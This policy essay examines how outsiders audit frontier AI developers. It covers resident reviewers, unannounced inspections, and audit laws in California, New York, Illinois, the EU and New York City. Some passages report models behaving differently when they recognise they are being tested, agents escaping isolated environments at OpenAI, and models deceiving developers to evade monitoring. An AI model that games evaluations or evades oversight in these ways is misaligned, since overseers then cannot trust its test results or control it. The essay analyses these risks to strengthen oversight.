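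An audit can reach AAL-2 on one subject and reveal nothing about another. If METR finds no serious misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, that is little evidence about the next largest run. Brundage and colleagues warn against treating one part of a company as if it represented the whole. A headline that OpenAI has "passed" an outside assessment would probably reflect that mistake.

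### Does a permanent presence replace surprise?

A resident reviewer who can open a system without asking anyone doesn't need to arrive unannounced, because staff don't know what the reviewer will look at next. METR's staff at Anthropic seem to have this freedom for most internal systems. A reviewer who must request each document or conversation gives the company notice every time, even after four months on site. Apollo's conversations with employees are therefore more like a series of announced audits.

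Longer stays also allow more checks. Suppose a safeguard is off on 5% of days and a reviewer checks it on one randomly chosen day each week. The chance of finding it off at least once is 26% over six weeks, 58% over four months and 93% over a year, provided nobody knows which day the reviewer will choose.

More time also helps reviewers notice missing evidence. When METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI first invited them for two days. They got a more complete set of transcripts only on their third visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

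Managers can still prepare. They know when a six-week or four-month assessment ends, so they can start a risky project the week after. Reviewers can deal with this by asking for the project schedule and returning at a time they choose. Managers can also avoid writing things down, or use channels that the reviewers can't see, which at OpenAI include Slack.

Legal privilege is a less obvious gap. Conversations in which a company seeks legal advice are often confidential by law, and METR can't see privileged information at Anthropic. If a company puts its lawyers in charge of investigating an incident, it may be able to keep much of the investigation from reviewers, whether or not it intends to hide anything. METR can dispute redactions in its own report, but it can't easily object to the withholding of a document it doesn't know exists. The company could list each privileged investigation by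 date and subject so that reviewers know which incidents they are missing.

Staff may also behave better because someone is watching, as the hospital study of survey weeks suggests. If they keep it up for years, the company has become safer. If the effect fades as staff get used to the reviewers, the reviewers may stop noticing problems at about the same time. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that embedded auditors go for drinks with the staff and find it hard to criticise people who have become almost friends. He also insists that auditors need access to people more than to documents, but close contact with staff is what makes criticism harder. The usual compromise is to rotate the reviewers, as is done with bank examiners, though this works less well when few people are qualified.

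### Audits that the model can see coming

Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, so an audit that is unannounced to staff can still alert the model. In August 2026 Transluce reported an experiment that kept the tasks the same and varied who the model believed it was talking to. Behaviour differed little on average, but models tended to be more cautious and to reason longer and more critically when they believed they were talking to employees of AI companies. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the person. According to Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, newer models no longer do this, which makes the problem harder to spot.

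Suppose a model breaks a rule in 2% of ordinary sessions but in 0.5% of sessions it suspects are tests. An evaluator who runs 10,000 obvious tests will get a precise estimate of 0.5%, a quarter of the rate in ordinary sessions. More tests of the same kind won't correct the error, just as more scheduled visits won't catch a missing press guard if the foreman always refits it beforehand.

Chiodo proposes sampling the model's behavior when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt objects that reviewing random sessions doesn't reveal new problems before they happen. Both points are fair, because ordinary sessions show how a model normally behaves, while designed tests show what it might do in situations that have not come up yet. An evaluator can use the ordinary sessions to check how misleading the tests are. This requires access to records of internal use, which Apollo will need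 for its third claim and which an AAL-1 auditor doesn't get.

### No announced inspections without notice

No AI developer appears to have agreed to an unannounced inspection by an outside body. The reported terms of Anthropic's and OpenAI's agreements don't mention one. A private agreement is possible, but a company would have good reason to publicise it.

The lack of unannounced inspections may matter little for the Anthropic systems that METR's staff can already open. An unannounced visit to a data centre could still let them compare the machines in use with the company's own account of its computing power. Unannounced checks would add more at OpenAI, where assessors' access depends on agreed tasks and approved contacts.

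Spot checks within an agreed period, as Charnock and colleagues describe, would suit both companies. The assessor would choose the day, the system and the people to interview. Anthropic has already done some of the preparation by giving METR's staff company hardware and office space.

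## Laws on auditing AI developers: notice, evidence and access

Anthropic and OpenAI negotiated the terms on which outsiders now work inside them. No American law on advanced AI gives those outsiders a right to arrive unannounced. Most of these laws cover what a developer must write down and publish. Illinois is the first state to require an outside audit, starting in 2028. The EU's AI Act allows some authorities to inspect without warning but doesn't require them to.

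Three state laws apply to AI developers: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Two other California laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, apply to auditors. Six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. The EU AI Act contains three regimes.

| Measure | Who audits | Notice | Evidence required | Access to code and staff | What becomes public | Maximum penalty |
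|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Nobody | No audit | Safety framework, model reports, incident reports | None for outsiders | Framework and model reports | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, New York | Nobody | No audit | Much the same as SB 53 | None for outsiders | Framework and model reports | $1 million, then $3 million |
| SB 315, Illinois | A private auditor the developer hires | Not mentioned | Opinion on compliance, assessment of internal controls | "All materials reasonably necessary"; no mention of staff | Summary and redacted report | $1 million, then $3 million |
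| AB 1405, California | Registered auditors, if anyone hires them | Not mentioned | Results, supporting documents, gaps in evidence | No right of access | Details of the auditor, not the report | Removal from the register |
| SB 813, California | State-designated auditors, if anyone hires them | Not mentioned | State agency will set criteria | No right of access | The criteria, not audit results | Loss of designation |
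| White House accord | An auditor the company works with | Not mentioned | Assessment of whether controls work | Not mentioned | Nothing required | None |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | European Commission | Written request with a deadline | Documents, then tests of the model | Can include source code | Nothing required | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| AI Act, Annex VII | Certifier | Not mentioned | Quality system, technical documents | Premises and data; the model itself as a last resort | Details of the certificate | Loss of certificate; fines as above |
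| AI Act, market surveillance | National authorities | None needed | Whatever the authority needs to check compliance | Source code as a last resort | Depends on the case | Fines as above |

### Rules that a company writes for itself

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, according to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A developer whose staff ignore the framework therefore breaks the law, even if the document is excellent. But the law doesn't provide for inspections, so documents are nearly all that outsiders will see. New York's amended act works in much the same way. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the laws in California, New York and Illinois as sharing one regulatory template, with Illinois's audit as the most notable addition.

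The developer also decides how much its framework promises. Suppose one company promises to read every transcript from its most dangerous tests within 24 hours, and another promises "appropriate monitoring". An auditor could show that the first company had left transcripts unread over a weekend, but could hardly ever show that the second had broken its promise. Penalties for violating a framework therefore give lawyers a reason to make it vague, and an audit requirement strengthens that reason.

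### What Illinois's auditors must find out

SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and whose group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 7 July 2026. Developers must hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify if that is later.

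The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with duties that include implementing its own framework, and must give a "detailed assessment" of its internal controls. An auditor who had read only the developer's policies couldn't honestly do either. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts these requirements with earlier laws that rely on developers' own documents and self-reporting.

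The Act is much less definite about how auditors should find this out. Audits must be "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In financial auditing, that phrase refers to detailed rules, such as the PCAOB's rule that auditors can't rely on inquiry alone. AI safety has no comparable rules. Evaluators said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that there are no standards for how they work with AI companies or for what their reports include. In the first years, auditors and developers will probably decide between themselves how much testing is enough.

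The Act also doesn't define the period an audit covers. A yearly audit could resemble a SOC 2 Type 2 report, with samples from all 12 months, or a Type 1 report on a single date. An auditor who wants to know whether the developer complied all year should insist on the Type 2 approach.

### Materials, staff and time

The Illinois Act entitles the auditor to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. This seems to cover logs and incident records, and probably code. The Act doesn't mention interviews, live systems or repeating the developer's tests. An auditor can ask for these in the contract, but the developer can refuse, and they might then argue about whether a running system counts as "material".

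Developers may restrict note-taking, copying and removal of materials, and may require the auditor to read everything on their premises. This protects secrets, but if the auditor can't keep evidence, a second auditor can't see which tests the first one sampled. AB 1405 will require registered auditors in California to keep the documents behind their results for at least ten years, so an auditor subject to both laws could have to keep documents that the developer won't let them copy or remove. It is unclear how many audits would fall under both, because AB 1405 covers controls needed for compliance with "state law", which appears to mean California law.

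The Act doesn't explicitly protect employees who report concerns to the outside auditor. It forbids retaliation against staff who work on serious safety incidents if they report a danger or a violation to state or federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. Other whistleblower law may still protect employees who talk to the auditor, but an OpenAI engineer who knows about the dispute over the three dismissals would want explicit protection.

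There is also no minimum length for an evaluation. NPR reports that SecureBio agreed to five business days to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model before its release and received four, although a voluntary standard for evaluators advises that at least 20 are often necessary. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work. At present, short notice is more of a problem for evaluators than for companies. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies AI capabilities, said outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release.

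Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the balance of power would change only if the law required evaluations and set how extensive they must be. Illinois law partly does this. Auditors will check whether a developer followed its own rules for assessing a model, but they don't have to test the model themselves.

### Who pays, who reads and what it costs to refuse

In Illinois, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. These rules would prevent crude bribery, but auditors in Gujarat faced a subtler pressure, because those known for leniency attracted more clients. Illinois does not limit how many years a developer may keep the same auditor, assign auditors at random or require back-checks.

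Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove trade secrets and information that could harm security or public safety, but must describe what it removed and why. The state's emergency management agency and the attorney general also receive the redacted copy, and if they ask for the report, the Act gives them access "with redactions". Regulators may therefore know little more than the public about the most sensitive findings, unless the attorney general obtains the full report another way, such as in a lawsuit. The Act does not give the auditor an explicit right to dispute redactions, which METR has at Anthropic.

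A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. Brundage and colleagues estimated that an AAL-2 audit, the first level that compares documents with practice, costs $1 million or more, so a first offence might cost no more than an audit at that level. Bad publicity would probably deter a well-known company more than the fine would. The penalty also gives developers little reason to choose a thorough audit over a cheap one, and an AAL-1 review might even satisfy the Act if the auditor was willing to sign.

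### California regulates auditors before it requires audits

On 9 September 2026 California enacted SB 813 and AB 1405, neither of which requires a developer to undergo an audit. SB 813 creates a voluntary scheme, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Under the bill's text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), nobody has to hire one of the auditors designated under it. By 2028 a state agency must publish criteria for these auditors, called "independent verification organizations" (IVOs). IVOs may accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result.

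AB 1405 deals more directly with the gap between documented and implemented controls. From 2029, only registered auditors may check the controls that AI developers or users need for compliance with state law. Their reports must cover whether the company has "implemented and adhered to" its safety protocols. They must also describe the limits of the audit, including any material gaps in the "evidence, information, systems, or access" available, so an auditor who saw only written policies would have to report that.

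In California, the report goes to the audited company, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it. Illinois will publish its reports, which must describe the method and the kind of information reviewed but need not specifically list gaps in access. A law that combined California's disclosure rule with Illinois's publication rule would let readers see how much an auditor had taken on trust.

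AB 1405 also bars auditors from checking their own work, which might cover an arrangement like the one Delve's accusers describe. Licensed accountants are exempt from some of these requirements if they follow their own profession's rules. When the bill was in committee, the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, objected that auditing was immature and costly, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Cost is a weak objection for a developer with $500 million in revenue, since a $1 million audit would be 0.2% of that. The objection is stronger for small firms that may need audits under other state laws.

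Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex (2026) that the two laws were a first step towards future audit requirements. Leaving audit requirements until later makes some sense, because there are few competent auditors for developers to hire. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI governance nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that the field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide.

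### The White House accord

The accord has the strongest wording of any American text on whether controls work, but no means of enforcement. Each company promises internal controls, an internal team to check them, outside assessments and a board committee to receive the results. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reports that the outside assessor must judge whether controls and monitoring are "operating as intended". Read literally, this commits the companies to tests of operating effectiveness, which documents alone cannot establish.

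But the accord doesn't name a common auditor or a testing method (Business Standard's *US AI accord*), and it doesn't give the assessor any particular access. It isn't legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding" (Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*). Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but didn't sign.

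A company could call a few interviews an assessment, and nobody would be entitled to object. But it would take some risk if it then told the public that outsiders had confirmed its controls, since California's suit against OpenAI concerns that kind of public assurance. The accord also can't replace the audit Illinois requires. Illinois lets developers comply through an equivalent federal law, regulation or guidance document only if it requires independent audits, and the accord requires nothing.

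### Three regimes in the EU's AI Act

Under Article 92 of the AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), the Commission may evaluate a general-purpose model, one that can do many kinds of tasks, to investigate the most serious risks or to check compliance when the information it has already requested is "insufficient". A provider with convincing documents may therefore never face a compliance evaluation. To get access to a model, the Commission sends a request that gives its reasons and a deadline. It can ask for access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including source code.

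The Commission could also test the public version of a model without asking, as any customer can. But it can't easily use Article 92 to see how the developer's staff handle a dangerous model before release.

Annex VII of the EU AI Act covers some "high-risk" systems, under rules that have not yet taken effect. A certifier examines the provider's quality system and technical documents, then carries out "periodic audits" to confirm that the provider "maintains and applies" the quality system. Confirming that the provider applies it takes more than reading documents, and the provider must let the certifier into the places where staff design, develop and test the AI system. The certifier may also run extra tests. The annex doesn't set a minimum frequency for audits or mention unannounced ones.

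Europe's medical device rules, by contrast, have required surprise audits since the PIP scandal. The AI Act came seven years after the Medical Device Regulation and relies on the same kind of certifier, but it doesn't require surprise audits. A company whose facial recognition system is certified under Annex VII therefore doesn't face the surprise audits that device law requires for makers of cancer-diagnosis software. Most other high-risk systems, including those that screen job applicants, don't need a certifier because their makers assess themselves.

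That leaves national market-surveillance authorities, which enforce product rules after a product is on sale. An earlier EU law, *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), gives them the power to make "unannounced on-site inspections", and the AI Act lets them use that power remotely. For example, an authority might ask over a video link to see a system's logs immediately, avoiding most of the travel that makes the FDA's surprise visits abroad expensive. An authority can get source code only after it has exhausted other ways of checking or found them insufficient.

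When the same company makes a model and a product built on it, the Commission has these powers over the product. It could in principle inspect a chatbot unannounced, but it has to write to the company before it can access the underlying model. The effect of all these powers depends on whether authorities have the staff to use them, which they are not required to do.

### New York City: two reviews of the same companies

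Since 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required a yearly independent bias audit of any automated tool that an employer uses to screen candidates for jobs or promotion. The employer must post a summary of the audit online and tell candidates about the tool.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), the New York State Comptroller's auditors re-examined 32 companies that the department had already reviewed. They found at least 17 potential cases of non-compliance, where the department had found one. The true gap could be smaller, since some of the 17 may concern the same company and a potential violation is not a ruling. But even if half of them were mistakes, the department would have missed most of the problems.

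Advance notice can't explain much of the difference between the comptroller's findings and the regulator's, because the law mostly requires companies to publish things, and every visitor sees the same web page. The two reviewers probably differed in how closely they looked and what they counted as a violation. A review that covers only documents can therefore still check them poorly. The comptroller in effect did a back-check of the regulator, which cost little because the 32 companies had already been chosen. Illinois's attorney general could do the same by hiring a second auditor for one developer a year, although the Act doesn't provide for it.

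### Should auditors compete for clients?

Fathom sponsored SB 813, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). Early versions, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have given certified developers a defence against claims for injury or damage. Later the bill would only have required courts to presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. The final law drops both provisions and treats an audit as "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a claim.

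Fathom argues that government should decide what counts as safe enough and leave specialists to work out how to measure it. Licensed auditors would compete to measure it better, and any that failed to meet the government's standards could lose their licence. Freedman argued that this would "insulate the facts" from the "coercive choices" of politics. The approach is attractive because few agencies could write a good test for a new model, and a test written into law would soon be out of date. ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* presents the bill as support for an ecosystem of independent evaluators.

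Keller Scholl, a policy analyst, calls the idea "catastrophically flawed" (Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*). He compares the auditors to the credit rating agencies, also certified by the government, that gave top ratings to bad mortgage securities before 2008. Banks paid for the ratings and could switch to a more compliant agency if an analyst objected. An agency that turned away business would have lost market share immediately, while punishment came about a decade later and never threatened an agency's survival.

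He also argues that customers may not want rigorous audits. People who buy a building usually want strict fire inspections because they don't want it to burn down. But much of the harm from a serious AI failure would fall on people other than the buyer, so buyers may prefer a lightly audited product if it has more features. In that case, an auditor's reputation for rigour would not attract customers.

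The Gujarat experiment supports Scholl's point about incentives, since the same audit firms reported more honestly when the plant hadn't chosen them. His view that random assignment would end the competition that is supposed to improve the science is less convincing. In Gujarat's second year, auditors were assigned at random but the most accurate earned more, so they still had a reason to compete. Paying AI auditors for accuracy is harder because nobody has a reference reading for whether a model is safe. Regulators could create a partial one by planting known faults in a developer's test environment, with the developer's consent, and paying auditors according to how many they find.

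Dropping legal protection from SB 813 also weakens Scholl's objection, because a developer gains less from seeking an easy certificate if it offers no protection in court. But the developer also has less reason to hire an IVO at all, and if no developers took part, the scheme would produce no evidence either way.

### What California could ask for next

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, defends the approach behind SB 53. Under this approach, the state trusts companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, because they hold most of the expertise, while public bodies verify their claims. The report's writers and advisers include people who now work at Anthropic, OpenAI, Transluce and California's Office of Emergency Services, so they know the subject well but have a stake in it.

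They consider SB 53 insufficient and want California to strengthen its system for evaluating AI, make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. They also identify early choices that will shape how the law works, including how detailed the frameworks should be. The level of detail deserves priority, because an auditor can only check specific commitments.

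California currently has limited means of verifying what developers report. It can sue, but SB 53 gives it neither inspectors nor audit reports. Incident reports are therefore its best chance of learning that a control has failed, and the definition of a reportable incident is narrow. Illinois's law, which closely follows California's definitions, covers four kinds of incident. Two require death or injury, and a third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

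As far as is known, the attack on Hugging Face didn't hurt anybody. A lawyer could argue that the agents didn't deceive OpenAI within the meaning of the fourth category, or that the risk of catastrophe didn't materially rise. If that argument succeeded, the developer wouldn't have to report the incident. Lawmakers could close the gap by requiring a report whenever a model gets out of an environment that the developer had described as isolated, whether or not anyone was harmed. The state would then have learned of the May escapes at OpenAI about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.
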